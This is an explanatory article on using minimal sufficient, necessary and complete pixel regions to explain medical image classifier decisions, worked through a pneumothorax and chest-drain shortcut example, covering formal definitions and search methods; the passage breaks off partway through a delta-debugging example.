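# Minimal regions in medical images as explanations of classifier decisions, and their risks

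## Image classifiers, hidden pixels and the smallest region that keeps a diagnosis

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "pneumothorax" to a chest radiograph. One way to explain the label is to find a minimal region, which is either the smallest part of the image that still yields the label when the rest is hidden, or the smallest part that must be hidden to change it. Computer vision researchers developed the idea in 2017 on everyday photographs of things such as seals and trucks. Others have since applied it to tissue slides, brain scans, skin photographs and pictures of the retina.

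Minimal regions are attractive in medicine because a doctor can look at a small patch and judge whether it shows anything medically relevant. It is less clear whether the patch reveals when a classifier depends on the wrong thing, or what happens when a doctor treats the patch as evidence about the patient, which the method does not measure.

### From radiograph to label

A classifier receives a radiograph as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The classifier is nearly always a neural network, which uses constants called weights in many layers of multiplication and addition to turn the pixel values into a score for each possible finding. Developers train the network on thousands of labelled radiographs, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels. Software has often extracted these labels from radiologists' written reports.

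A system turns a score into a label by reporting the finding only when the score reaches a threshold. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compares an emergency physician with hChestXR, a commercial system that scores eight findings from 1 to 100, reports those above 50 and marks their place on the image. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) ran one system over 15,786 radiographs from a single year at a large university hospital. Lowering the pneumothorax threshold from the vendor's 0.208 to 0.079 raised the share of images flagged from 10.6% to 30.5%. In a sample of 200 inpatient images, the lower threshold raised the share of pneumothoraces caught from 76% to 96%, though the sample held only about 25 of them. The share of pneumothorax-free images that the system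 correctly passed fell from 90% to 71%.

Because the threshold is a choice, researchers usually evaluate the scores themselves with a measure called the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, an AI system reached an AUC of 0.965 on 125 radiographs, while six groups of readers working without AI ranged from 0.607 to 0.908.

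A high AUC does not show what in the images produced the scores, and inspecting the network's weights helps little. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) review attempts to understand networks by studying their internals. They write that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated features, so examining units one by one does not produce a list of reasons for its decisions.

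Even very small image classifiers can be hard to understand from their weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of classifiers with only about 125,000 weights each, but no means of running them. The model did local arithmetic well, for example inferring that one network had stopped training after about three updates, but Ahmed found no sign that it traced how an image leads to a label. It mistook three classifiers of fast-food photographs for classifiers of CIFAR-10, a well-known set of animal and vehicle pictures, and made the same mistake with a satellite-image classifier that was 99.57% accurate. These results come mostly from single runs.

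Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, had more success with small game-playing networks, but it was limited. Frontier language models could often name the game, but mostly from the input layer, which records where objects appear on the board. On new games they mostly missed what the actions do. When a language model had written a network's weights to a plan, two models turned the network back into code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. Ordinary training leaves no such plan to recover, and Goworek and colleagues call the functions of a trained network's parts "almost impossible to disentangle". For medical networks, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) offers a partial solution by splitting the internal signals into features that people can sometimes put into words.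 Its starting point is that the internals remain inaccessible to physicians.

### Hiding pixels

What anyone can do is alter the image and run the classifier again. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 explanation methods that rest on this principle of taking away part of the input and recording what changes. For images the tool is a mask, a map that gives each pixel a value *m*, with 1 for "keep" and 0 for "hide". Whatever replaces the hidden pixels is the fill, which may be black, grey, blur, noise or synthetic tissue. The edited image then follows from a simple rule:

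edited pixel = *m* × original pixel + (1 − *m*) × fill

No fill is wholly neutral, since a flat green patch, for instance, can itself count towards labels that go with grass.

Masks can be used to find two kinds of minimal region in an image. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) define the "smallest sufficient region" as the "smallest region of the image that alone allows a confident classification", and the "smallest destroying region" as the smallest one "that when removed, prevents a confident classification". A month earlier, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, had described a "preservation game", which looks for the smallest part that must stay to keep the score up, and a "deletion game", which looks for the smallest part whose removal makes the score drop sharply. Dabkowski and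 Gal acknowledge the similarity.

The sufficient region and the destroying region can differ a lot. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph of seals in which the sufficient region is tiny, covering only part of one animal's face and its whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, yet the classifier was over 90% confident that it was a seal. The destroying region is much larger because it has to hide the evidence for every seal in the picture. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same point with a photograph of two dogs. Either dog is enough for the label "dog", so both must be hidden to remove it.

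That paper also calls the pair the "smallest evidential region" and the "smallest susceptive region". The terms have never been standardised, and people use "minimal necessary region" loosely for both. *Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026), which presents a method for medical images, describes the region it extracts as sufficient for the classifier's decision in one place and as necessary for it in another. The procedure optimises sufficiency. It runs the classifier on the kept region, over a blank or random background, and never hides that region to test whether the label changes.

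From here on the words have fixed meanings:

- A **sufficient region** is a part of the image that yields the original label with everything else hidden.
- A **necessary region** is a part whose hiding changes the label with everything else in view.
- A **complete region** is both at once, a category that Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define formally.
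- Any of these is a **minimal region** when dropping any part of it would destroy the property in question.

An image can contain several minimal regions of different sizes, as the example of the two dogs suggests, so a minimal region is not always the smallest one in the image.

The smallest region also depends on the threshold, so two hospitals with the same network and the same image could get different explanations purely because they set different thresholds. Suppose a radiograph scores above 0.208 and a hospital lowers its threshold from 0.208 to 0.079. Any region that keeps the score at 0.208 or more also keeps it above 0.079, so the smallest sufficient region can only shrink or stay the same. The smallest necessary region can only grow or stay the same, because hiding it must now push the score below 0.079.

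### Regions and heat maps

Heat maps, the more familiar kind of explanation, rank pixels by their importance to the classifier. Grad-CAM, a common method, builds a heat map from gradients in the network's last convolutional layer (a layer that scans the image for local patterns). These gradients measure how strongly the classifier's score for a label responds to small changes in the layer's signals. The map usually highlights part of the image with soft edges. Grad-CAM does not test whether any particular set of pixels would be enough to produce the label.

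A minimal region implies a prediction that the label will stay the same if the rest of the image is hidden, or that it will change if the region itself is hidden. Anyone who can run the classifier can check this, which is why Fong and Vedaldi call their method testable. They used the same kind of check on a competing heat map method, which had highlighted the rear bumper of a truck. When they obscured a box around the bumper, the score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Obscuring a box placed according to their own mask lowered the score sharply.

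The result of such a test holds only for one image and one fill, and a small change to the region can change the label. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that a classifier labels "ladybug" when it gets nothing else. When it also gets a few more pixels from the same photograph, it changes the label to a young newt, although it labels the whole photograph a ladybug. More important for medicine, the test measures the classifier's behavior and not the patient's condition, so a patch of a radiograph can pass even if it shows nothing medical.

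### The chest drain

The standard example of how that happens is pneumothorax, air in the space between the lung and the chest wall that lets the lung collapse partly or completely. The review *Spontaneous Pneumothorax* describes the key sign on a radiograph as the pleural line, the thin white edge of the lung, with a dark gap free of lung markings between it and the chest wall.

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that runs through the chest wall and lets the air out. The drain is easy to see on a radiograph, but it is not evidence of a pneumothorax, because doctors insert it after the diagnosis and also use drains for fluid, blood and pus. In hospital data, though, the drain and the label tend to appear together. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019)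 had a radiologist review the pneumothorax cases in the test set of a large public collection, and 80% had a drain. A network that had learned to detect drains would do well on such a test.

A spurious cue, which many papers call a "shortcut", is an image feature that correlates with the label in the data but isn't evidence of the disease. Dabkowski and Gal describe a dataset where only the polar bear images contain snow, so a classifier can identify every polar bear by detecting snow. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists medical examples: pen marks on photographs of skin lesions, and the patient's position in images for detecting COVID-19.

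When a classifier relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax, the patients at risk are those who do not have a drain yet. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. The classifier they examined had an AUC of 0.94 on cases with a drain but only 0.77 on untreated cases, a difference that the overall AUC of 0.87 did not show.

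Newer models still have this problem, but its size varies. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, deliberately trained a network on data where drain and disease mostly coincided. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images that kept the pairing and 0.23, far worse than guessing, on images that reversed it. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a gap of only 0.840 to 0.812 for a classifier built on MedCLIP, which was trained on radiographs and reports, although some of their drain annotations were wrong.

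A minimal region should be useful here. If part of the chest tube is sufficient for the classifier to output "pneumothorax", the classifier doesn't need the pleural line in that image. A sufficient region on the pleural line is less informative than it looks, because the tube alone might also have been sufficient.

### Three uses

People want minimal regions for different jobs, and evidence that they do one of them well does not carry over to the others.

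*Auditing a model* means looking for patterns in its behaviour across many images. Covert and colleagues distinguish explanations of a single prediction from explanations of a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and an audit requires the second kind. Each minimal region explains only one prediction, so the auditor has to collect and compare many of them. A developer who repeatedly finds these regions on drains has learned something useful about the model, and an occasional misleading region does little harm.

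*Checking a single prediction* is harder. A clinician has one radiograph, one label and one region, and must decide whether to believe the label. Suhail and colleagues propose minimal evidence as a "diagnostic sanity check" for this purpose. If the region is on a drain, the clinician has a fair reason to set the label aside and read the film unaided. A region on the lung is reassuring only if labels with such regions are right more often than labels without them. Establishing that requires a comparison with the patients' true diagnoses, which rerunning the classifier cannot provide.

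A region used for *pointing a clinician to disease* is a claim about the patient, such as where the pneumothorax is. hChestXR marks images for this purpose. Some systems learn the task directly. The network that Rudolph and colleagues tested was trained on marked regions suspicious for disease, with a penalty whenever its own boxes missed them. A minimal region is derived without such training, from how the classifier behaves when parts of the image are masked. A small fragment of the pleural line that keeps the diagnosis meets the definition better than the full line, because it is smaller. A clinician who takes that fragment for the extent of the disease will underestimate it, even when the classifier is right and the fragment lies on real pathology.

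## What the definitions guarantee, with a worked pneumothorax example

Most of the formal theory of minimal regions comes from Hana Chockler, David Kelly and their colleagues at King's College London. They built it on the study of actual causality, which concerns what it means for one particular event to have caused another. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) treats every pixel as either visible or hidden and examines which pixels bring about the label. Its definition covers sufficient regions, and Kelly and Chockler add definitions of necessary and complete ones.

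### The formal conditions

Let *N* be the classifier, *x* the image and *N*(*x*) its label. For any set of pixels *R*, let keep(*R*) be the image with only *R* visible, and hide(*R*) the image with only *R* hidden, using the same fill in both. In this notation, the terms already introduced become:

- *R* is **sufficient** if *N*(keep(*R*)) = *N*(*x*).
- *R* is **necessary** if *N*(hide(*R*)) ≠ *N*(*x*).
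- *R* is **complete** if it meets both conditions.
- *R* is **minimal** in any of these senses if no smaller set inside *R* has the same property.

Without the minimality condition, the whole image would count as an explanation of its own label, because it is always sufficient. The condition compares a region only with the smaller sets inside it, not with regions elsewhere in the image. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) gives the same definitions but uses 1 for a hidden pixel and 0 for a visible one.

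The theory assumes that pixels are causally independent, meaning that hiding one doesn't change the others. Chockler and colleagues defend this as accurate for images, because a classifier works on the data and not on the things the data depict. The assumption also limits the causal claim to the classifier's input. A patient has a drain because of the pneumothorax, but in the input the drain and the pleural line are separate groups of numbers, and either can cause the label without the other.

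### An invented radiograph

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a classifier gives a radiograph 5 points for the pleural line (A), 6 for a chest drain (D) and 1 for the rest of the lung (L). A hidden part scores 0, and the classifier outputs "pneumothorax" at 5 points or more. The full image scores 12.

| Parts | Score with only these visible | Score with only these hidden | Sufficient | Necessary |
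|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | yes | no |
| D | 6 | 6 | yes | no |
| L | 1 | 11 | no | no |
| A, D | 11 | 1 | yes | yes |
| A, L | 6 | 6 | yes | no |
| D, L | 7 | 5 | yes | no |
| A, D, L | 12 | 0 | yes | yes |

The pleural line and the drain are each a minimal sufficient region. Neither is necessary, because hiding one leaves the other in view. The label disappears only when both are hidden, so {A, D} is the only minimal necessary region. It is also the only minimal complete region.

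Suppose a tool displays one sufficient region and happens to pick {A}. The display is correct, since the pleural line alone does produce the label, and a doctor who sees the line highlighted will reasonably conclude that the classifier has learned to recognise the disease. But the same classifier gives a false positive for a patient whose lung has healed and who still has the drain, because D + L = 7. It also misses a small untreated pneumothorax with a faint line worth 3 points, because A + L = 4. After doctors insert a drain, the score rises to 10 and the label appears, too late to help with the diagnosis. Such a classifier would produce the gap that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured between treated and untreated cases.

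The radiograph of the small pneumothorax with its drain in place would have exposed the problem. The pneumothorax line is too faint to reach 5 points even when the lung's points are added, so {D} is the only minimal sufficient region and a correct tool has to show it. Whether one region reveals the spurious cue therefore depends on which radiograph someone examines.

Another quick check is to hide the pleural line on the original radiograph and run the classifier again. The label stays, so something other than the line must be enough for it. The opposite result would also be informative for a monotonic classifier, one for which revealing more of the image never removes the label. Kelly and Chockler prove that for such classifiers, every sufficient region shares pixels with every necessary region. If hiding the line had removed the label, {A} would have been necessary, and the drain alone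 could not have been sufficient.

### How often one image has several regions

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each of 50,000 everyday photographs into 49 patches. They looked for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. For 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough. They report an average of 1.6 to 1.9 non-overlapping sets per photograph, depending on the search method, but this does not fit their breakdown, in which 79% to 87% of photographs had only one.

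A search without a fixed grid found more. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) searched nearly 4,000 photographs this way. With the same 90% requirement, 48% of the photographs had at least two non-overlapping sufficient regions, and with no requirement on confidence, 92% did. In one photograph labelled "tennis racket", two of the regions include part of the racket and have a confidence of about 0.23 each, while another is a piece of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. An explanation that showed only one of the racket regions could hide the fact that the shorts are also sufficient.

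*Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest published match to the invented radiograph. The researchers studied a classifier for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, on a test set of 95 radiographs. They cut each radiograph into segments and used synthetic healthy lung as the fill. In 17% of the radiographs, two or more segments were each enough to raise the probability of effusion above 99%.

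White and colleagues read this off an equation fitted to the classifier's outputs, which works much like the invented point system. In one radiograph, the all-healthy version starts at −4.9 points, and a probability of 99% requires 4.6. One segment adds 11.7 points, enough to reach 99% alone, and another segment elsewhere in the lung is also enough alone. Removing the label usually required replacing more than one segment with healthy lung. One replacement was enough in 17% of radiographs, while 78% needed two, three or four. White and colleagues had discarded images that tubes and other devices heavily obstructed, so their figures provide little information about drains.

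They also explain why some popular importance scores cannot reveal this pattern. Methods such as LIME describe the probability as a sum of the segments' contributions. If either of two segments alone is enough for a probability of 0.99, their contributions should add up to nearly 2, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

Kelly and colleagues report that none of their brain scans or skin photographs had more than one sufficient region. This may be partly because a brain tumour or skin lesion often sits in one place, while fluid can collect in several. The two groups also used different fills and divided the images differently, so their results are hard to compare.

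In theory, an image can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient regions. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening give the example of an entirely green image and a classifier that gives its label when at least half the pixels are green. Any half of the pixels is then a minimal sufficient region, so an image with an even number of pixels *n* has *n*! / ((*n*/2)!)² such regions. They prove that no image of that size can have more. An image divided into 49 patches could have about 63 trillion.

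Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should be one of these regions or all of them together. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, compare the problem to an election in which three people vote for a candidate who needs only one vote. Under their definition, each vote explains the victory, while under one they attribute to Mothilal and colleagues, only the three votes together do, which Chockler and Halpern find counterintuitive. The combined explanation has an advantage for someone auditing a medical classifier, though. In the invented radiograph it is {A, D}, which includes the drain, while a single region might leave it out.

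### How confident the classifier has to be

A sufficient region can keep the label but lose almost all of the confidence. In a photograph from Kelly and Chockler, a classifier labels the whole image "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, and gives a small region the same label with a confidence of only 0.04. This can happen because the classifier chooses the highest-scoring of many categories, and 0.04 can still be the highest score. A medical classifier with a fixed threshold avoids the most extreme cases, since a region has to reach the threshold to receive the label.

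Kelly and Chockler address this by requiring the region to keep at least a fraction δ of the original confidence. If the points in the invented example stand in for confidence, a region must score at least 10.8 when δ = 0.9. Neither the line nor the drain reaches that score alone, so {A, D}, with 11 points, becomes the only minimal sufficient region. A doctor would now see the drain, but could not tell that it could have produced the label without the line. Merging regions in this way would also help explain why Chockler, Kelly and Kroening found several regions in far fewer photographs once they required 90% of the confidence.

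Stricter requirements produce larger regions. Across three classifiers and three collections of photographs, Kelly and Chockler's sufficient regions covered about 4% of the image on average. Regions that were complete and also reproduced the original confidence exactly covered about 53% on average, and the one for the washbasin covered 82%. A doctor can inspect 4% of an image closely, but a region that covers half of it does little to narrow down where to look.

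### Pixels that count against the label

Suppose the invented radiograph also contains a skin fold (F), which this classifier counts as one point against pneumothorax. The full image now scores 11. The pleural line is still sufficient with 5 points, but the line and the fold together score 4. Adding pixels from the same radiograph has removed the label, although the full image still has it.

Real classifiers behave this way too. In Kelly and Chockler's example, revealing just 10 or 20 more pixels of a photograph (the paper gives both figures) changed the classifier's label from ladybug to newt. Such a classifier is not monotonic, so the rule that every sufficient region overlaps every necessary region no longer holds for it. In the invented radiograph, hiding the drain and the lung leaves the line and the fold with 4 points, so {D, L} is now a necessary region, but it shares no pixels with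 the sufficient region {A}.

With everything else hidden, {D, L} scores 7, so it is sufficient as well as necessary. Neither the drain nor the lung is both sufficient and necessary on its own, so {D, L} is a minimal complete region. It leaves out the pleural line, even though the patient has a pneumothorax that the classifier can detect from that line alone. A doctor who saw this region would probably dismiss a correct label. The other complete region is {A, D}, and the definition does not favour either one.

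### One fill or every possible fill

Researchers who study explanations with formal logic ask for a stronger guarantee. A set of pixels *R* is an abductive explanation if the label stays the same whatever the other pixels contain, so that *N*(*y*) = *N*(*x*) for every image *y* that matches *x* on *R*, and no smaller set inside *R* has this property. A contrastive explanation, the logical counterpart of a necessary region, is a minimal set of pixels whose values can be changed to alter the label while the other pixels stay fixed.

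The skin fold shows how much harder the abductive test is. {A} fails as soon as the hidden area can contain the fold. With one fold, {D} and {A, L} still pass with exactly 5 points each. But "every possible content" includes images with a second fold elsewhere, which lowers both to 4, so they fail. An abductive region must be large enough that nothing in the hidden area could outweigh it. Passing the test would not make a region medically sound. With a single fold, the drain passes alone, but the pleural line passes only together with the lung.

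The single-fill definition lacks this protection. Pixels that produce the label on a black background may not produce it on a grey one, or when half of the original radiograph is restored.

Researchers accept the weaker guarantee partly because they can compute it. Logic-based methods need the classifier as an explicit function, and in practice they need it to be monotonic or linear, which image classifiers are not. Chockler and colleagues considered regions that work whatever the other pixels contain, but found them much less intuitive as explanations of images, citing the results of Anchors, an earlier tool with a similar aim.

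As a compromise, Kelly and Chockler require the region to be sufficient for every fill in a chosen set. The set can include other images, with the region pasted on top. If the set contains every possible image, the region is an abductive explanation. If the set contains the partly hidden versions of the original, the region overlaps every necessary region, even when the classifier is not monotonic. {D} and {A, L} both pass this version of the test, and each overlaps both {A, D} and {D, L}.

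A region that works for many fills also works for any one of them, so it must contain a region that is minimal for that one. Kelly and Chockler state the reverse containment, apparently by mistake. {A, L} is a counterexample to their version, because no minimal single-fill region contains it. Their experiments used one constant fill, so the regions they measured are not guaranteed to work for many fills.

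### When the blank image already has the label

The definitions also allow an explanation with no pixels in it. Suppose that the fill is black, and that a black patch in place of the pleural line looks enough like trapped air to score 5 points. Every edited version of the radiograph then contains either the line or the black patch, so the classifier always labels it "pneumothorax", even when the whole image is hidden. As Chockler and colleagues state, the only minimal sufficient region is then the empty set.

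The radiograph would have no necessary region, because hiding any part of it, or all of it, would not change the label. Kelly and Chockler write that a necessary region always exists, since the whole image can serve as one if nothing smaller does, but this is true only when the classifier gives the fully hidden image a different label. Running the classifier once on the fill alone would show whether it does. Without that result, a reader cannot know whether a search for necessary regions could have succeeded.

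### Why nobody can search exactly

Checking that a region is sufficient takes one run of the classifier, but checking that it is minimal can take far more, because it means ruling out every smaller set of pixels inside the region. Kelly and Chockler's sufficient regions averaged 2,173 pixels, and the number of subsets of a region that size has 655 digits.

If the classifier were monotonic, only 2,173 runs would be needed, because if removing each pixel on its own destroys the label, removing several cannot bring it back. This reasoning fails when some pixels count against the label, because removing a useful pixel and a harmful one together may keep the label even when removing the useful one alone does not.

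Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of pixels is a minimal sufficient region is co-NP-complete. One smaller set that also works is enough to refute a false claim of minimality, but no fast method can confirm every true claim unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Kelly and Chockler extend the result to necessary and complete regions, and to regions that must work for many fills. These theorems describe the worst case over all classifiers, so the problem might be easier for a particular network, but nobody has a method that exploits this for ordinary image classifiers.

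Practical tools, including the King's College group's program ReX, therefore use an approximate search, which returns a region that passes the sufficiency test but may contain pixels it does not need. In the invented radiograph, a tool could return {A, L} when {A} is sufficient, and a doctor might wrongly infer that the rest of the lung mattered. In a paper about real images, "minimal region" nearly always means a small region found by an approximate search.

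### Explaining "normal"

The definitions work poorly for the label "normal", which applies to many medical images. In the invented example, a radiograph fully hidden by an ordinary fill scores 0, so the classifier labels it "no pneumothorax". The minimal sufficient region for every radiograph with that label is therefore empty. Any two-label classifier has this problem with one of its labels, because it must assign one of them to the fully hidden image.

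Necessary regions are only occasionally more useful. Hiding part of a healthy lung does not normally create signs of disease, so there may be no such region. One can exist when something in the image has suppressed the finding. Suppose an image of a pneumothorax has a line worth 4 points, a lung worth 1 and a fold worth −1. The total is 4 and the label is "normal". Hiding the fold raises the score to 5 and changes the label, so the fold is a necessary region for "normal". A doctor who saw it would know where to look again.

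Heat maps also work poorly for normal images. In *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023), two explanation methods emphasized the edges of the image when a model detected no nodule. They did this whether the scan had no nodule or the model had missed one, so the pattern could not help a doctor tell the two cases apart.

Doctors cite absent findings when they explain a diagnosis to each other. *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) borrows the medical idea of a pertinent negative, a factor that must be absent for the conclusion to hold. For example, cough, cold and fever fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. Hiding pixels cannot directly test for a pertinent negative, because the relevant feature is not in the image.

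Chockler and Halpern argue that the general theory of causal explanation can handle absence without a new definition. They describe a region by two probabilities, β and α. β is a lower bound on the probability that an image gets the label "no tumor" when its pixels in that region are set to their values in the scan under study. Among images that already have those pixel values and that label, α is a lower bound on the probability that a pixel from the region belongs to a minimal set of pixels whose change would produce the label "tumor".

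Rare diseases make this too easy to satisfy. If only one scan in a thousand shows a tumour, almost any single pixel leaves the label at "no tumor" about 99.9% of the time, so it would count as an explanation. Chockler and Halpern therefore propose calculating the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring values of α and β very close to 1. An adequate region would then have to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites.

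That leaves the problem of finding it. Existing tools rank pixels by importance and add them in order, but a tumour can appear anywhere in the brain, so for "no tumor" Chockler and Halpern see no obvious ranking. They suggest two ways to use medical knowledge:

- **Suspicious areas.** A radiologist who explains a negative finding to a colleague points to the most worrying places and says why they are harmless. The formal version considers only images in which everything outside those places has a neutral colour.
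- **A net of pixels.** If doctors know the smallest size a tumour can have, an explanation can consist of pixels that cannot belong to a tumour, spaced more closely than that size. No tumour could then fit between them.

Both ideas are sketched without experiments. Restricting attention to suspicious areas requires someone to choose those areas, and a missed disease may well lie outside them. The net suits compact tumours better than pneumothorax, whose sign can be a thin line along the edge of the lung, so the net would have to be very fine.

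Kelly and colleagues consider sufficient and complete regions less informative for negative labels, so they instead ask what change would make the classifier report disease. Their method finds the most similar image that the classifier labels as diseased and looks up a sufficient or complete region for it. It then shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the negative image, step by step, towards the brightness values in that region. If the label does not change, the method enlarges the rectangle.

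They tried this on 560 brain scans and 277 skin photographs that classifiers had labelled negative. Complete regions changed the label for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin photographs, within set limits on how different the new image could look. They have not yet tested whether clinicians find the results useful.

The altered image does not have to look like real disease. Kelly and colleagues regard that as a strength, because a medically meaningless change that produces the label exposes a fault in the classifier. In the invented example, adding a drain to a healthy lung raises the score from 1 to 7. But their method copies brightness values and a location, not shapes, so it would produce a bright patch rather than a recognisable tube. An auditor would learn that brightening that spot changes the label, but would still have to work out that the classifier was responding to drains.

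## How the smallest region is searched for

Many classifiers work on images of 224 by 224 pixels. These 50,176 pixels have far too many subsets to test, so every practical method needs a rule for choosing which ones to try. Methods also differ in whether they require the classifier's label, its score, its gradients or the signals inside the network. This can determine which method is used in hospitals because, as Chockler and colleagues point out, healthcare networks are often proprietary and outsiders cannot analyse their internal layers.

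The choice of what replaces the hidden pixels is largely separate from the choice of search method. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new explanation methods by recombining the ways existing methods hide features, measure the effect and summarise it.

### Adjusting a soft mask

Fong and Vedaldi let each mask value lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a pixel can be partly hidden. The score then changes gradually with the mask, so gradient descent can adjust the mask in small steps, calculating at each step which values to raise and which to lower. This requires the classifier's gradients, which a product that returns only a label or a score does not provide.

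In the deletion game, which looks for a necessary region, the steps reduce this sum:

λ₁ × Σ(1 − *m*) + λ₂ × Σ‖∇*m*‖^β + score of the edited image

The first term is the hidden area. The second is the roughness of the mask, where ∇*m* is the difference between neighbouring mask values and β is 3. The third is the classifier's score for the original label, averaged over small random shifts of the image. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight area and roughness relative to the score. The preservation game is a search for a sufficient region, so it penalises the visible area and rewards a high score.

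The roughness term is included because a neural network's score for a label can fall for reasons unrelated to the hidden object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's photographs, a mask that should have removed a pole left it visible and added sharp shapes to the sky. In another, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. Both edits lowered the score but provide little evidence of how the network treats ordinary images.

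Penalising area does not prevent scattered masks, because hiding 100 scattered pixels adds the same penalty as hiding a block of 10 by 10. But the block has 40 places where a hidden pixel touches a visible one, while the scattered pixels have 400, so their roughness is ten times as high. Fong and Vedaldi also optimise a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells and enlarge it, which rules out fine patterns.

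These precautions could make the method work poorly for pneumothorax. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method did poorly on very small objects and blamed the area and roughness terms. Each cell of the coarse mask spans 1/28 of the image's width, which is much wider than a pleural line, so the method would probably cover the line with a broad patch or miss it.

A mask can still expose a spurious cue. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon, and hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar of sauce did. Fong and Vedaldi looked at some of the training photographs for that label, and spoons did seem more common than jars.

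The search takes 300 steps and does not guarantee a minimal region. Gradient descent can settle on a mask that no small adjustment improves, even if a very different mask would be better. The sum it minimises also contains no threshold for the classifier's score, so the classifier may still assign the same label. Checking this requires turning the soft mask into a definite region and running the classifier again. Fong and Vedaldi did this for 5,000 photographs, and the scores fell quickly whether they filled the regions with blur, noise or a constant colour.

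Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, search for sufficient regions by giving the mask a limited budget of visibility, so raising one pixel's share lowers the others'. The search also adjusts the budget and penalises large ones. It replaces the hidden pixels with a mixture of a distorted copy and a blurred copy of the image. In one test, they kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest from the surrounding image. The classifier's average confidence in the label was 74%, compared with 24% for Extremal Perturbations, a 2019 method from the same line of work as Fong and Vedaldi's. A 500-step search took 49 seconds per image, and a 50-step search took 5 seconds.

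Trędowicz and colleagues also repeated the search from five random starting points. Two of the resulting regions for the same classifier overlapped on about 60% of their combined area. For two classifiers of different designs, the overlap was only about 13%. They conclude that the two designs use different evidence, but low overlap does not prove this, because each classifier may have several sufficient regions and each search returns only one.

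### Removing parts one after another

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduces sufficient input subsets, a method that uses only the classifier's score, without gradients or soft masks. The method hides each visible pixel in turn, finds the one whose loss lowers the score least, and leaves that pixel hidden. It repeats this until every pixel is hidden, then restores them in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold.

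In the invented radiograph with a skin fold, the pleural line adds 5 points to the score, the drain adds 6, the lung adds 1 and the fold subtracts 1. The label requires 5 points. The method hides the fold first, because that raises the score from 11 to 12, and then hides the lung, the line and the drain in that order. When it restores the drain, the score is 6, so the drain is the first sufficient region.

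The method then sets the drain aside and starts again with the other parts. This time it returns the pleural line, which scores exactly 5 points. The lung and the fold together score 0, so the method stops. The doctor sees both the drain and the line, which avoids the problem of a tool that might show only the line. Carter and colleagues prove that hiding all the regions in such a collection removes the label, unless the collection covers the whole image. But the regions cannot overlap, so the collection may leave out a sufficient region that shares pixels with an earlier one.

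The method is slow because finding the first region in an image with *p* pixels takes *p*(*p* + 1)/2 runs of the classifier. This comes to 307,720 runs for the 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits that Carter and colleagues used. A 224 by 224 pixel image needs about 1.26 billion runs, which would take about two weeks at a thousand runs per second.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, made the search practical for larger photographs. Their version uses gradients to estimate which pixels matter least and hides many of them at once. The regions it finds are still sufficient, but they may be larger than those from the slow search.

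Carter, Mueller and colleagues also trained two networks of different designs on the same digits and gave each one the regions found for the other. Those regions were usually not enough to keep the label, which overlap figures could not have shown. Grouping similar regions from many images revealed that the convolutional network relied mainly on short strokes, while the other used pixels from all over the digit. A hospital could audit a medical classifier in the same way.

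#### Removing whole groups

Delta debugging is faster because it tries to discard large groups first. Programmers use it to shrink an input that crashes a program until only the parts that cause the crash are left. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies it to image classifiers, preserving the predicted label instead of the crash.

Their example has eight parts, of which only parts 2 and 4 matter:

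1. Hiding parts 1 to 4 changes the label, but hiding parts 5 to 8 does not, so the search discards 5 to 8.
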